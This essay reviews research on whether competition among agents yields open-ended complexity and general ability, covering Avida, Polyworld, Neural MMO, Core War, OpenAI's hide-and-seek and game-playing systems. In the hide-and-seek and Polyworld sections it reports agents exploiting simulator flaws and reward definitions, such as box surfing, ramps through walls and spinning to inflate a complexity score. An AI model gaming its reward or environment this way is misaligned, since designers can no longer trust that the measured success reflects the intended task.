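No population in the last row evolved EQU, although each produced about 21 million different programs on average, compared with 12 million when every function earned energy. The programs also competed for the same limited space, but without rewards for simpler functions, this competition favoured small programs that reproduced quickly.

The middle row is encouraging for curriculum design. The difference between 34% and 46% could be due to chance, and EQU evolved at least once under every combination of missing rewards, so learners need some intermediate steps but no particular one. The steps also don't all have to be improvements. In one population that Lenski and colleagues traced in full, EQU appeared after 111 steps, of which 45 were beneficial, 48 neutral and 18 harmful. The last step before EQU destroyed a simpler function and more than halved the program's fitness.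 When the researchers reversed that mutation in the first program that could perform EQU, the program lost that ability, so a training method that accepted only improvements would have blocked this route.

Lenski and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they "stacked the deck" by rewarding useful stepping stones. They reply that evolutionary theory requires this, since complex features arise by modifying simpler ones that were already useful. That is a good answer to someone who doubts evolution, but it doesn't help the argument about richer worlds much, because that argument needs the other agents to supply the stepping stones. In Avida, the researchers supplied them by giving larger rewards for harder logic functions, and the programs never set each other new logic problems. The rewards also stopped at EQU, so a program that could do something harder would have gained nothing from it.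 The experiment shows that blind variation can lead to a complex function when researchers reward the simpler ones along the way.

### Complexity stops at good enough

Polyworld comes closer to the original argument, because its agents have brains and interact directly. In slides titled *Evolution Selects For and Against Complexity*, Polyworld's creator, Yaeger (2007), proposes to follow the path that led to natural intelligence by evolving nervous systems in an ecology. The agents move around a flat world, which they see as a row of coloured pixels. They fight, mate, and eat both food and the agents they kill. Each agent's genes determine the layout of its neural network, and the network's connections change during the agent's life. Two agents reproduce if they both try to mate in the same place.

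Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, wanted to know whether natural selection makes these brains more complex. They measured the complexity C of a network X with neurons xᵢ as

C(X) = H(X) − Σ H(xᵢ | X − xᵢ), summed over all neurons.

H(X) is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the whole network's activity. Each term in the sum is the unpredictability that remains in one neuron when you know what all the others are doing. If the neurons are independent, the sum equals H(X) and C is zero. If they all do the same thing, the network is only as varied as a single neuron, so C is small. C is large when neurons do different things but still depend on each other.

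Complexity can also rise by chance, because life has to start simple and random change then has more room to increase complexity than to reduce it. To control for this, Yaeger and colleagues ran each simulation twice. They recorded every birth and death in a normal first run. In the second run, births and deaths happened at the same times, but the parents and the agents that died were chosen at random. The population size therefore matched the first run's at every moment, but good genes gave no advantage. They ran ten such pairs, each lasting about 400 generations.

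For roughly the first 4,000 of 30,000 time steps, complexity grew faster with selection than without it. The first agents couldn't sustain their numbers, so the population had to improve or die out. Complexity then levelled off in the runs with selection. In the runs without selection it drifted upwards, overtook the others by about step 7,000 and stayed higher to the end. Yaeger and colleagues explain that evolution had found a "good enough" solution. Most changes to it made an agent worse, so selection now kept complexity stable.

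This is a serious problem for the premise that competition keeps requiring more ability. The agents never stopped competing for food or killing each other, but a competitor only has to keep up with its rivals. Once they all share an adequate solution, the safest course is to keep it. The argument also assumes that general ability will require fewer resources than other ways of keeping up, but in most of these runs a modest brain required fewer.

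The plateau may not be a general rule, for two reasons. In three of the ten runs with selection, complexity rose again after step 20,000, apparently because a new behaviour had spread, so some plateaus may be temporary. The world was also deliberately simple. Yaeger and colleagues expected more niches and richer interactions to produce more complex brains, but they hadn't yet tested this. *Evolutionary Selection of Network Structure and Function* (2010) reports that neural complexity in Polyworld grows during periods when the agents are adapting their behaviour. This is consistent with both the plateau and the hope that a more demanding world would end it.

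In *Evolution and Complexity* (2008), Miconi argues that the long-run growth of complexity in evolution is best understood as a passive trend, with no general pressure behind it. Yaeger and colleagues think this view and the view that selection drives complexity could both be right. Selection could raise or lower each species' complexity or leave it unchanged, while complexity across the whole tree of life spreads out more or less at random. If so, a large enough world should produce some very complex organisms, but a typical population wouldn't be under pressure to become very complex.

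Selecting for complexity directly doesn't help. When Yaeger and colleagues did so in preliminary experiments, average complexity rose to about 0.9, compared with 0.275 under natural selection. But the agents consistently spun around, probably because spinning maximised the variety in what they saw. This makes Clune's doubts about rewarding an algorithm directly for producing intelligence look reasonable.

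### More competitors in the same game

*Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019) uses reinforcement learning instead of evolution, in a world modeled on massively multiplayer online games. Agents search a map for food and water, and can attack each other with three weapons that differ in range and damage. An agent's only reward is one point for each time step it stays alive. Survival is trivial for an agent on its own, as in the example of one-player Go, but food grows back slowly, so surviving gets hard as other agents fill the map.

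To save computation, up to 16 agents shared one network and so counted as a species. Suarez and colleagues trained groups of up to 16, 32, 64 and 128 agents, with one, two, four and eight species respectively. They then compared groups by putting agents from two of them into the same world, because skilled rivals make a world more dangerous and lifespans from separate worlds can't be compared directly. Agents from the larger group always lived longer. However, the larger groups had both more agents and more species, so the tournaments don't show which of these mattered.

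The researchers also varied the number of agents and the number of species separately on a fixed map. With more agents, the population explored more of the map, because agents spread out to avoid competition. With more species, each tended to settle in its own region. A single species usually followed one long path into the map, whereas eight species followed many shorter ones. But on maps that changed from one world to the next, groups of every size explored well, so crowding wasn't necessary for exploration. The species also differed mostly in where they lived, which isn't a new kind of skill, and all the tests took place within the same game.

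Suarez and colleagues call competition between agents "a curriculum magnifier, not a curriculum in and of itself", and point out that jungles produce more biodiversity than deserts. On this view, an environment has to offer something worth competing over. Their agents were also tiny by modern standards, with 50,000 to 100,000 parameters each, and agents with larger networks might have found more to do in the same world.

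The next additions to that world came from its human designers. *Neural MMO v1.3* (2020) notes that the version used for these experiments had no progression system, the feature that lets characters in such games advance. By the time of a public competition described in *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (2023), the designers had also added equipment, computer-controlled characters to hunt, a deadly fog that closed in on the players, and trade, which the agents could learn but had not invented.

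### Measuring open-endedness

Whether novelty has stopped depends on how novelty is counted. The best-known test in artificial life is the set of activity statistics that Mark Bedau and colleagues proposed in 1998. Each component of a population, such as a gene, has a count, called its activity, that grows for as long as the component persists. Selection should remove harmful genes, so a gene that lasts is probably useful. Because a gene can also last by luck, researchers compare the counts with those from a "neutral shadow", a copy of the run without selection, much like the random runs in Polyworld. They classify evolution as unbounded if useful new components keep arriving and total activity keeps growing.

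Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, report that only one artificial system, Geb, had ever passed the test. Geb is a grid world of fighting creatures with neural networks, somewhat like Polyworld. But nobody claimed that Geb matched nature's creativity, and critics dispute whether a gene's survival shows that it is useful. The test can also count an endless series of small adaptations as unbounded even if nothing gets more complex, so it doesn't measure open-endedness as Hughes and colleagues define it, relative to an observer.

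Soros and Stanley propose four conditions that any open-ended evolutionary process must meet:

1. Individuals must do something nontrivial before they can reproduce.
2. New individuals must create new ways to meet that requirement.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
4. Nothing in the way the system represents individuals may limit their size or complexity.

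Trees illustrate the second condition, since giraffes couldn't have evolved before there were trees to feed on. Avida seems to fail this condition because its list of rewarded functions never changed. Neural MMO's agents had networks of fixed size, so they didn't meet the fourth. It's harder to find a condition that Tierra failed, because its programs created openings for each other and could grow longer. Yet it didn't produce an explosion of complexity. Soros and Stanley don't claim that their conditions are sufficient, and Tierra is a reason to suspect that they aren't.

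They tested the second condition in a simulation they built, called Chromaria. Its creatures are coloured shapes that can reproduce only if they plant themselves in a place whose colours match theirs. At first, the only coloured places are along the border, but each creature that plants itself adds its own colours to the world. In a control version, creatures couldn't see each other, so those already planted created no new opportunities for later ones. After 50,000 attempts at reproduction, the creatures' paths varied about three times as much in the normal version as in the control in one world (1,273 against 380 on the researchers' measure of variance), and two and a half times as much in another.

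The control had little chance of doing well because it removed most of the places where a creature could plant itself, and 50,000 attempts can't show that novelty would last. Chromaria is still interesting because its creatures don't compete directly. Every creature that plants itself eventually gets to reproduce. Other agents may therefore matter less as rivals than as part of the environment. If so, fiercer competition would be the wrong way to get more novelty. Even the first condition needs careful adjustment. *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) describes the requirement for reproduction as one of evolution's "delicate levers" and says that little is known about how to use them.

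### Language models as a source of mutations

Random mutation improves programs slowly, and a language model trained on a lot of code can suggest better changes. Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) used language models to write competing strategies for two-player games, including a pursuit game. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to Core War, the game whose programs Ray had thought unlikely to evolve.

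In Core War, programs called warriors share one memory and try to make each other crash. Kumar and colleagues start with a single warrior and ask GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to write and modify challengers. Within each round, the search keeps the best warrior of each behavioural type, which preserves unusual but promising ones. The round's champion then joins the list of opponents, and the next champion has to do well against the whole list. The method is named after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, that species must keep evolving just to hold their place among other evolving species.

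When Kumar and colleagues evolved warriors against one fixed human-written opponent at a time, they got specialists. Together, these beat or tied 96% of 294 human-written warriors, but on average each one beat or tied only 28%. When warriors instead evolved over successive rounds against a growing list of champions, they became more general, beating or tying a rising share of human-written warriors they hadn't met in training. Although this generality is limited to one game, it's the best support in any of these simulations for the idea that changing rivals favour general ability over narrow tricks.

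Novelty doesn't seem to last any longer, however. Within each run, the warriors' behaviour changed more and more slowly. Kumar and colleagues partly expected this, because adding a tenth champion to a list changes the challenge less than adding a second. They hadn't expected 96 separate runs, started from different warriors, to become more alike in behaviour. The code stayed as varied as before, so the runs were finding different ways to write a similar all-round strategy. The convergence is weak, and on their fitted curve it would take an exponential number of rounds to complete. But it suggests that generality and novelty can conflict, because the inhabitants of a world with one good all-round strategy have less and less reason to try anything else.

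Keeping old opponents involves a similar trade-off. Warriors that faced the full history of opponents formed 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles than those that faced only the latest champion, but a longer history makes each new opponent matter less.

The language model brought in human knowledge, since it had learned programming from human code and its instructions included a short Redcode manual. That knowledge wasn't enough by itself, because a warrior it wrote in one attempt beat only 1.7% of the human-written ones on average. Most of the improvement came from selection, but selection acted on proposals that already looked like programs, whereas Ray had to invent a new language to get working mutants at all. The old champions also never adapt to the new ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many warriors evolve at once in a shared world, which would bring Core War closer to Tierra.

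## Hide-and-seek: six strategies from one simple game

The programs in Tierra and the agents in Polyworld had no task except to survive and reproduce. A team at OpenAI instead gave its agents a game of hide-and-seek among movable objects and had them play each other hundreds of millions of times. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) reports that the agents went through six strategies, which included building shelters and using ramps to get over walls, although no reward depended on touching an object.

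### The rules

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated physical world. The world contains two ramps, three to nine movable boxes, and fixed walls and rooms whose layout changes from game to game. At least three of the boxes are elongated, so they work well as wall panels. Each agent is a sphere that can move, turn, grab an object in front of it, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

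A game lasts 240 time steps. The first 40% are a preparation phase, during which the seekers can't move and nobody earns a reward. In each later step, every hider gets 1 point if all the hiders are out of sight, and loses 1 point if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. The only other scoring rule is a 10-point penalty for going too far outside the play area, an 18-metre square.

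The agents receive the positions, velocities and sizes of whatever is in front of them and in plain view, along with readings from 30 distance sensors, so they don't have to learn to interpret images.

They learn by self-play with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For each action that an agent took, PPO estimates the advantage A, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average action in that situation. It then adjusts the policy to increase the average of

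min(r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A).

Here r is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and the clip function keeps r between 0.8 and 1.2. PPO makes good actions more likely, but its objective stops increasing once a good action has become 20% more likely in a single round of updates. This prevents sudden changes that would destabilise training.

PPO also discounts future rewards slightly. A point earned 100 steps from now counts for 0.998^100, or about 82%, of a point earned immediately, so later rewards can still reinforce work done in the preparation phase. OpenAI notes in its post on the experiment that it used the same algorithms and training system as for OpenAI Five, its Dota program. The new behaviour therefore didn't depend on a new way of learning.

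### How each strategy created the next problem

At first, the seekers learned to chase and the hiders learned to run away. After about 25 million games, the hiders began using the preparation phase to build shelters, pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them in place. Chasing no longer worked, so the seekers needed a way into the shelters.

After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to drag a ramp up to the shelter and jump over the wall. Within 10 million games, the hiders responded by moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building the shelter.

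Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last strategy, because the seekers seemed to have no tools left. But after about 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to move a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This "box surfing" works because an agent can move itself without touching the ground, and a box it is holding moves with it. The hiders then learned to lock all the unused boxes before building the shelter.

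The last defence only partly worked. The hiders' reward kept falling after they discovered it, probably because one or two hiders often didn't have time to lock every box. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. Hiders also divided the work when they built shelters, often bringing one box each.

These strategies build on each other, unlike the moves in rock-paper-scissors. A team that defends against surfing still builds a shelter and locks the ramps. This may also explain why the hiders learned to defend against ramps so quickly. They already knew how to drag and lock objects, whereas the seekers had to discover that a ramp could get them over a wall.

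The timing also shows how hard it is to tell when new behaviour has stopped appearing. About 270 million games passed between ramp defence and box surfing, more than twice as many as in all the earlier training. Anyone who ended the experiment at 300 million games would have concluded that the game supported only four strategies. Baker and colleagues write, however, that the range of possible strategies is "inherently bounded" and that agents probably won't find more than these six unless somebody extends the environment.

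The first four stages are fairly well supported. Baker and colleagues saw a similar progression in a simpler world with a single room in one corner. Ramps couldn't be locked there, so the hiders dragged the ramp into the room before blocking the doors. This is good evidence that the agents were responding to the rules of their particular world. *SRL* (2023), a paper about running reinforcement learning on more than ten thousand processor cores, lists the same four stages for the original environment. In *AutoDIME* (2022), agents in a larger version of the one-room world soon learned to chase and to barricade themselves in, but they sometimes reached the two ramp stages only with help from a "teacher" that chose where the boxes and the ramp started.

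Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, used flying agents, which made ramps pointless. They rewarded hiders for blocking doors and windows and trained them on four levels of increasing difficulty. The hiders learned to seal themselves in. In a 3.3-million-step comparison run without the levels, they learned only to run away. Kamal and colleagues report that their hiders learned to build shelters in 2.3 million steps, compared with 25 million in OpenAI's original experiment. But the original figure counts whole games, which come to about 6 billion steps, and OpenAI's hiders had no reward for blocking doors. The replication therefore shows that a hand-made curriculum can produce shelters quickly, but it is weak evidence on whether competition would have produced them by itself.

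### The amount of experience required

With the default settings, agents needed 132.3 million games to reach ramp defence, somewhat more than the sum of the milestones above. Those games contained 31.7 billion time steps and took 34 hours on OpenAI's large distributed system. The network was small, with 1.6 million parameters. Baker and colleagues call the amount of experience enormous and think agents probably needed it because the reward isn't directly aligned with the behaviour that emerges. An agent that moves a box at random almost never ends up better hidden, so agents first build a useful shelter by chance.

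The batch size, the amount of experience PPO uses for each update, also mattered. The default was 64,000 chunks of ten time steps each. Reducing it to 32,000 barely changed the number of games the agents needed to reach ramp defence, but at 16,000 and 8,000 they never reached it in the number of games the team allowed. They might have reached it eventually, but a researcher with a smaller budget could easily have concluded that the game didn't lead to tool use.

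Training also required a second network, called the critic, to predict future rewards. OpenAI gave the critic the full state of the world, including what the agents couldn't see. When the team limited the critic to what the agent could see, agents trained with the same amount of computation never got past using ramps.

All of these runs had the same rules, the same rewards and opponents that were also learning, so ramp defence would have helped the hiders in every run. But the hiders found it only when the training was large enough and the critic had enough information. This is the kind of difficulty Ngo's hard paths hypothesis describes.

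### Less variety, fewer strategies

Baker and colleagues then made the environment more uniform in several ways, keeping the batch size constant:

| Agents per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | random | none | 4 |
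| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | fixed | none | 2 |

In two of the runs that stopped at two stages, the second strategy was cruder than building a shelter. The hiders ran away and carried boxes as shields.

Baker and colleagues take this as evidence that randomisation helps new strategies emerge, even though it gives the agents a wider range of situations to master. The largest losses came from removing the walls. This reduces randomness, but it also means hiders have to build shelters entirely from boxes instead of using walls as part of them. The results therefore don't show how much of the loss was due to less variety and how much to having less to build with.

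One hider and one seeker were enough to produce all six stages when the world had random walls. Larger teams made a difference only without the walls, and they didn't fully make up for the loss. This fits the view of Suarez and colleagues that competition magnifies a curriculum the world already contains.

Smaller design choices also mattered. Agents needed far more experience when the researchers changed the minimum number of elongated boxes, or gave each agent its own lock instead of one shared by its team. The balance between the two sides may matter too. *Visual Hide and Seek* (2019), a separate experiment in which the hider learned from images, found that a hider at a disadvantage developed richer internal representations of its surroundings, while one that was too strong didn't need them.

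In one of several other games the OpenAI team tried, the hiders earned extra points by eating food while hidden. Each piece of food disappeared when eaten, and a new one appeared elsewhere in a central square. When the square's sides were a fifth as long as those of the play area, the hiders learned to build a shelter around the whole square. When they were a quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small shelter for themselves. The slightly harder world produced less sophisticated behaviour because training settled on a simpler strategy that worked well enough.

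In another game, the seekers tried to collect food and the hiders had to protect it. The researchers hoped the hiders would build a very large fort. Instead, to the whole team's surprise, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. Two hiders pushed while a third followed at a distance, ready to bring a box without blocking its teammates' way out. This strategy is as impressive as any in the main experiment, and it shows that other rules can also lead to tool use and teamwork.

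### Flaws in the simulator

In the earliest version of the game, the play area had no boundary. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Finds A Way* that the hiders picked up a wall and ran away with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. Because they always won this way, they had no reason to build a shelter. The later strategies could appear only after the team added walls around the play area and a penalty for leaving it. In this case, competition stopped producing new strategies, and the designers restarted the autocurriculum by changing the environment.

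The agents found other flaws after that. Some hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, so it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Baker and colleagues also list box surfing among the inaccuracies that agents exploited, and want future work to find ways to generate environments without such unwanted behaviour.

This makes the count of six strategies less impressive, since the last two, surfing and the defence against it, wouldn't exist with correct physics. The agents can't know which rules are mistakes, so discovering an unplanned use for a box seems to take the same kind of search as discovering a planned one. But a skill that depends on a mistake in one simulator is useless elsewhere, so these discoveries count for less as steps toward general ability. They also show that the designers still had work to do after training began. Dharna and colleagues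 conclude that designing an environment is often iterative, with people removing exploits as agents find them.

### Competition compared with curiosity

Agents can also explore without opponents if they receive a reward for novelty. Researchers call this intrinsic motivation. Baker and colleagues tested a simple version that counts how often the agent has been in each state S and pays it

0.1 / √N(S),

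where N(S) is the count. The first visit to a state earns 0.1, the hundredth earns 0.01, and the agent does best by seeking out states it has rarely visited.

The results depended on what counted as a state. When it included only the boxes' positions on the floor, a single agent learned to get around and moved the boxes a lot. When the researchers added the boxes' rotation and velocity, or used everything the hide-and-seek agents observe, the boxes moved much less. A more detailed state can be new in many ways, most of which don't involve moving a box to a new place. Random network distillation rewards an agent for reaching states where one network can't yet predict the output of another, fixed network. Although it was designed for such detailed observations, it did only slightly better.

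Baker and colleagues argue that curiosity, unlike competition, needs a person to pick out the interesting features of the world. OpenAI adds that the curious agents moved objects around with no apparent aim, while the competing agents did things people recognise, such as building shelters. It concludes from this that competition will scale better as environments become larger and more complex.

The comparison shows that an opponent gives exploration a direction. It's weaker evidence about scaling, because the amount of movement is only a rough proxy for meaningful interaction, and a hider in a good shelter hardly needs to move. Competition also relied on human guidance. The designers didn't have to specify the interesting states, but they chose a game in which shelters are useful and supplied panels, ramps and locks, so that winning required reaching those states.

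### Five transfer tests

Baker and colleagues wrote five new single-agent tasks to test whether the skills were useful for anything else. They trained the hide-and-seek agents further on each task and compared them with agents pretrained by curiosity and agents trained from scratch.

| Test | What the agent has to do | Result of pretraining on hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and predict how many went left and right | Slightly worse than pretraining by curiosity |
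| Lock and Return | Find a box in a world of six rooms, lock it and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order it must discover, using ramps to move between rooms | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Construction From Blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
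| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as training from scratch, but slightly slower learning |

In Object Counting, the researchers tested whether the agent already kept track of objects it could no longer see. They froze its network and trained only a small new part to read the count from its memory.

The last result is the most surprising, because these agents had built shelters in an enormous number of games but learned to build one around a cylinder no faster than a network that started with random weights. The tasks also used the same actions, observations and types of object as hide-and-seek, which should have made transfer easy.

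Baker and colleagues think the skills were "entangled and difficult to fine-tune", meaning the agents could move boxes precisely in the original game but couldn't quickly separate that skill from its setting and use it elsewhere. They suspect that the three modest gains came from reusing learned features (internal descriptions of what the agent observes), and that success on the other two tasks would have required reusing skills.

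The test procedure may have made this worse. Before each task, the researchers reset the network's final layer, which turns its internal features into actions. They also zeroed the inputs that describe hiders and the preparation phase. If an agent had learned to build only when the preparation clock was running, the test removed its cue. Neither change would matter much to an agent that understood what a shelter was, but both make it harder to tell how much transferable skill the agents had.

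Baker and colleagues also tested agents from each of the six stages. On Lock and Return, performance rose with every stage, and agents from the last stage did 20% better than those from the first. In the two construction tasks, agents that had only learned to run and chase did about as well as agents that had mastered shelters and ramps. On Object Counting, first-stage agents did extremely well, but later agents lost the ability. The autocurriculum produced more advanced strategies at every stage, but of the abilities tested, only navigation and memory improved steadily.

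The agents did better when the game itself changed a little. Without further training, they coped fairly well with four to six hiders, three or four ramps, and more boxes than they had met before. The researchers judged this by the hiders' reward, which fell only gradually. But both teams faced the unfamiliar situation, so the hiders' reward could also have held up because the seekers got worse at about the same rate.

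Baker and colleagues expect skills to become more general as more diverse environments make agents use each skill in more contexts. Their experiment makes it plausible that agents adapting to each other will produce complex behaviour, but it gives little reason to expect that this behaviour will amount to general ability. It therefore supports a weaker claim than OpenAI's post, which says the results suggest that such agents "may one day produce extremely complex and intelligent behavior".

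### The same game with a pretrained model

*AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, October 2026) returned to hide-and-seek with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model already trained on a vast amount of web data. One hider prepares the scene, then hands over to one seeker. Both see only first-person images, which a neural network generates from the simulator's geometry. They don't receive the coordinates that the 2019 agents had, and they act by writing short Python programs.

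The agents learn by keeping notes. Each role starts with an empty "playbook". After every round of five games, the model reviews what it did and saw, works out what went wrong, and writes lessons for the next round. The hiders used panels to build a shelter by round 4, after no more than 20 games. The seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10, after no more than 50. In one game, a seeker's first jump fell short, so it moved the ramp closer and tried again.

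In the body of their paper, Chi and colleagues say that comparing these figures with the 25 million and 100 million games that the same steps took in 2019 doesn't give a direct ratio of efficiency, because the two kinds of agent had different things to learn. Yet they make a similar comparison in the abstract, where they claim "a substantial gain in learning efficiency" over conventional reinforcement learning. The 2019 agents started with random weights and had to discover how objects move and what could be done with them. GPT-6 Astra already knew about objects, tools and geometry, but it had to connect that knowledge to what it saw and did, notice why an attempt had failed, and correct it.

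A count of games also leaves out what the model learned before its first game. Its training data may have included descriptions of the 2019 experiment, which had been public for seven years. The rerun also provides limited evidence, because Chi and colleagues describe only one recorded run and report no success rates for it. They list only shelters and ramps as milestones, so it's unclear whether these agents would have gone on to defend against ramps.

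In 2019, the agents learned to build shelters from the game and their opponents, without any human data, but they couldn't readily use the skill in a slightly different task. In 2026, the model most likely got the idea of a shelter from human data and used the game to practise building one with the available panels. The speed of the second experiment is therefore evidence that pretraining is valuable, but it barely supports the view that a rich world can supply the concepts itself. The same note-taking procedure also improved scores in four other simulated worlds, but those involved familiar things such as dogs, sheep and cars. A more informative test would use objects that behave unlike anything people have written about, so that the model couldn't rely on what it had read.

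## Capture the Flag, Dota 2 and StarCraft II: strong play that stays inside the game

In 2018 and 2019, DeepMind and OpenAI also trained agents in commercial video games, which are far more complex than hide-and-seek and have skilled human players to test the agents against. If a complex world full of rivals pushes agents toward general ability, these games should have been a good place to see it.

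*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes how DeepMind trained a system to play Capture the Flag, a mode of the shooting game Quake III Arena in which two teams try to steal each other's flags. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which controls a team of five heroes who try to destroy the opposing team's base. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) presents AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, a game in which each player runs an economy and an army.

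| | Capture the Flag agents | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents in training | 30 agents that learned together | Its current version in 80% of games, older versions in 20% | A league of current and past agents |
| Amount of training | 450,000 games | 10 months, about 7 × 10²² operations | 44 days, with 12 agents learning at once |
| Result against people | Two agents captured 16 more flags per game than two experienced players | Beat the world champions, team OG, 2–0 | Rated above 99.8% of ranked players |
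| What people supplied | The list of events that earned points | A hand-written reward and scripts for buying items | 971,000 recorded games by strong human players |

Berner and colleagues report 770 petaflop/s-days, or about 7 × 10²² operations. This excludes the computation needed to play the games.

### What the designers built in

The Capture the Flag agents learned nothing when winning was the only reward, because wins were too rare and came too long after the actions that led to them. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore also rewarded 13 kinds of event for which the game awards points, such as picking up a flag, and adjusted the weight of each during training. At intervals, an agent that was losing to another copied the better agent's network and reward weights, and the training program randomly changed some of the copied reward weights. Reward weights that helped agents win therefore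 spread through the population. This method needs less human judgement than most reward design, though people still chose the list of events.

OpenAI Five needed more help. It could play only 17 of Dota's 117 heroes, and the team removed several items that let a player control more than one unit. Hand-written scripts selected each hero's items and abilities. The team also used its knowledge of the game to write a reward function that gave points for things like collecting resources, and found these extra points important for successful training.

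The designers also helped the system explore. Roshan is a monster that kills inexperienced heroes, so agents learned early to avoid it and kept doing so even after they were strong enough to win. The team randomized Roshan's health in each training game, so it was sometimes weak enough for a beginner to kill. This added a small hand-made curriculum to a system that otherwise relied on self-play.

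AlphaStar relied most on human games. Each agent first learned to imitate them, and imitation alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. Reinforcement learning then penalized the agent whenever its choices differed from those of the network trained by imitation. Some agents also received rewards for following an opening from a human game.

Vinyals and colleagues measured how much human data mattered in a simplified version of the training, with one map and one match-up. They used Elo ratings, a chess system in which a larger lead means a higher chance of winning. AlphaStar scored 1,540 with all its uses of human data, 936 with imitation but no reinforcement learning, and 149 with reinforcement learning but no human data. StarCraft's easiest built-in opponent scored 418, and a program that did nothing scored 0.

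An agent that learned only from playing others ended up weaker than an opponent meant for beginners. Longer training might have improved it, but Vinyals and colleagues give a good reason to expect that it would still struggle. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will use aircraft badly if it tries them and lose more often, so training discourages the attempt. To discover that aircraft are useful, it would have to get thousands of steps roughly right by chance. This fits Ngo's hard paths hypothesis, since the better strategy exists but small improvements don't lead to it.

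### Why self-play can go in circles

StarCraft also has many strategies that beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. In such a game, self-play can look successful without making progress. If version 1 of a rock-paper-scissors agent always plays rock, and each later version trains until it beats the one before, then version 2 plays paper, version 3 plays scissors, and version 4 plays rock again.

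Every version scores 1 against its predecessor, so a chart of these results would show steady success. But version 3 loses to version 1, and version 301 merely draws with it after 300 rounds of training. Against a pool containing one rock player, one paper player and one scissors player, every version has the same average score:

(0 + 1 − 1) / 3 = 0.

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) explains that self-play assumes a game is transitive, meaning that an agent that beats the latest version will also beat all the earlier ones. The paper proves that any two-player game is the sum of two parts if both players have the same options and one's gain is the other's loss. In the transitive part, the result is the difference between the players' skill ratings. In the cyclic part, each player's wins against some opponents are exactly balanced by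 losses to others.

A made-up game shows how cycles can also hold back skill. The result is the difference in skill plus the rock-paper-scissors score, and in each round of training a learner can either raise its skill by 0.1 or change its style. If the learner trains against its last version, changing style gains a full point, so it keeps changing style and its skill never rises. If it trains instead against an equal mix of rock, paper and scissors players, changing style gains nothing on average, so it raises its skill. After 11 rounds against this mix, it leads by 1.1 in skill and beats all three players, including the one whose style counters its own.

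This is the main reason to train against a population. OpenAI Five played older versions of itself in a fifth of its games so that it wouldn't lose the ability to beat them. Each Capture the Flag agent played with and against a changing selection of the other 29 in its population.

Balduzzi and colleagues compared training methods on Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players secretly divide ten coins among three areas and the player who wins more areas wins the game. A split of 5-4-1 loses to 1-5-4, which loses to 4-1-5, which loses to 5-4-1. For the same amount of training, the final agent from ordinary self-play did worse than populations trained by any of three other methods. In the best of these, each strong agent trained mainly against opponents it could already beat. This keeps the population varied because each agent improves the strategy it already has. In rock-paper-scissors, training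 rock to beat paper would turn it into scissors, and the population would lose a strategy.

When the researchers kept every agent that self-play had produced instead of only the last, self-play slightly outperformed two of the other methods on Blotto. Much of what it had learned was therefore still in the discarded agents. Balduzzi and colleagues also say their own method could fail if every agent has a particular weakness, because the population may fill up with specialists that each exploit one opponent and are useless against the others.

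### The shape of real games

If most games were like rock-paper-scissors, it would be hard to explain why self-play ever works. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents how many strategies of about the same skill beat each other in cycles. The shape is narrow at both ends because there are few ways to play perfectly and few ways to lose to everyone. It is wide in the middle, where playing style matters a great deal.

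They prove that the middle can be enormous. If each player can send the other n bits of information through its moves before either a win or a loss becomes impossible, the game has at least 2ⁿ strategies (rounded down) that can recognise each other from these signals. Their wins and losses against each other can follow any pattern, including a single cycle through all of them. Noughts and crosses allows 5.58 bits, or 47 such strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Ten minutes of StarCraft, Dota or Quake allow at least 36,000 bits.

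No sensible person would play most of these strategies, since they often involve losing on purpose. A learning algorithm might still switch among them, because it starts with no information about what sensible play looks like. Czarnecki and colleagues point out that cycles can therefore cause more trouble for algorithms than for people.

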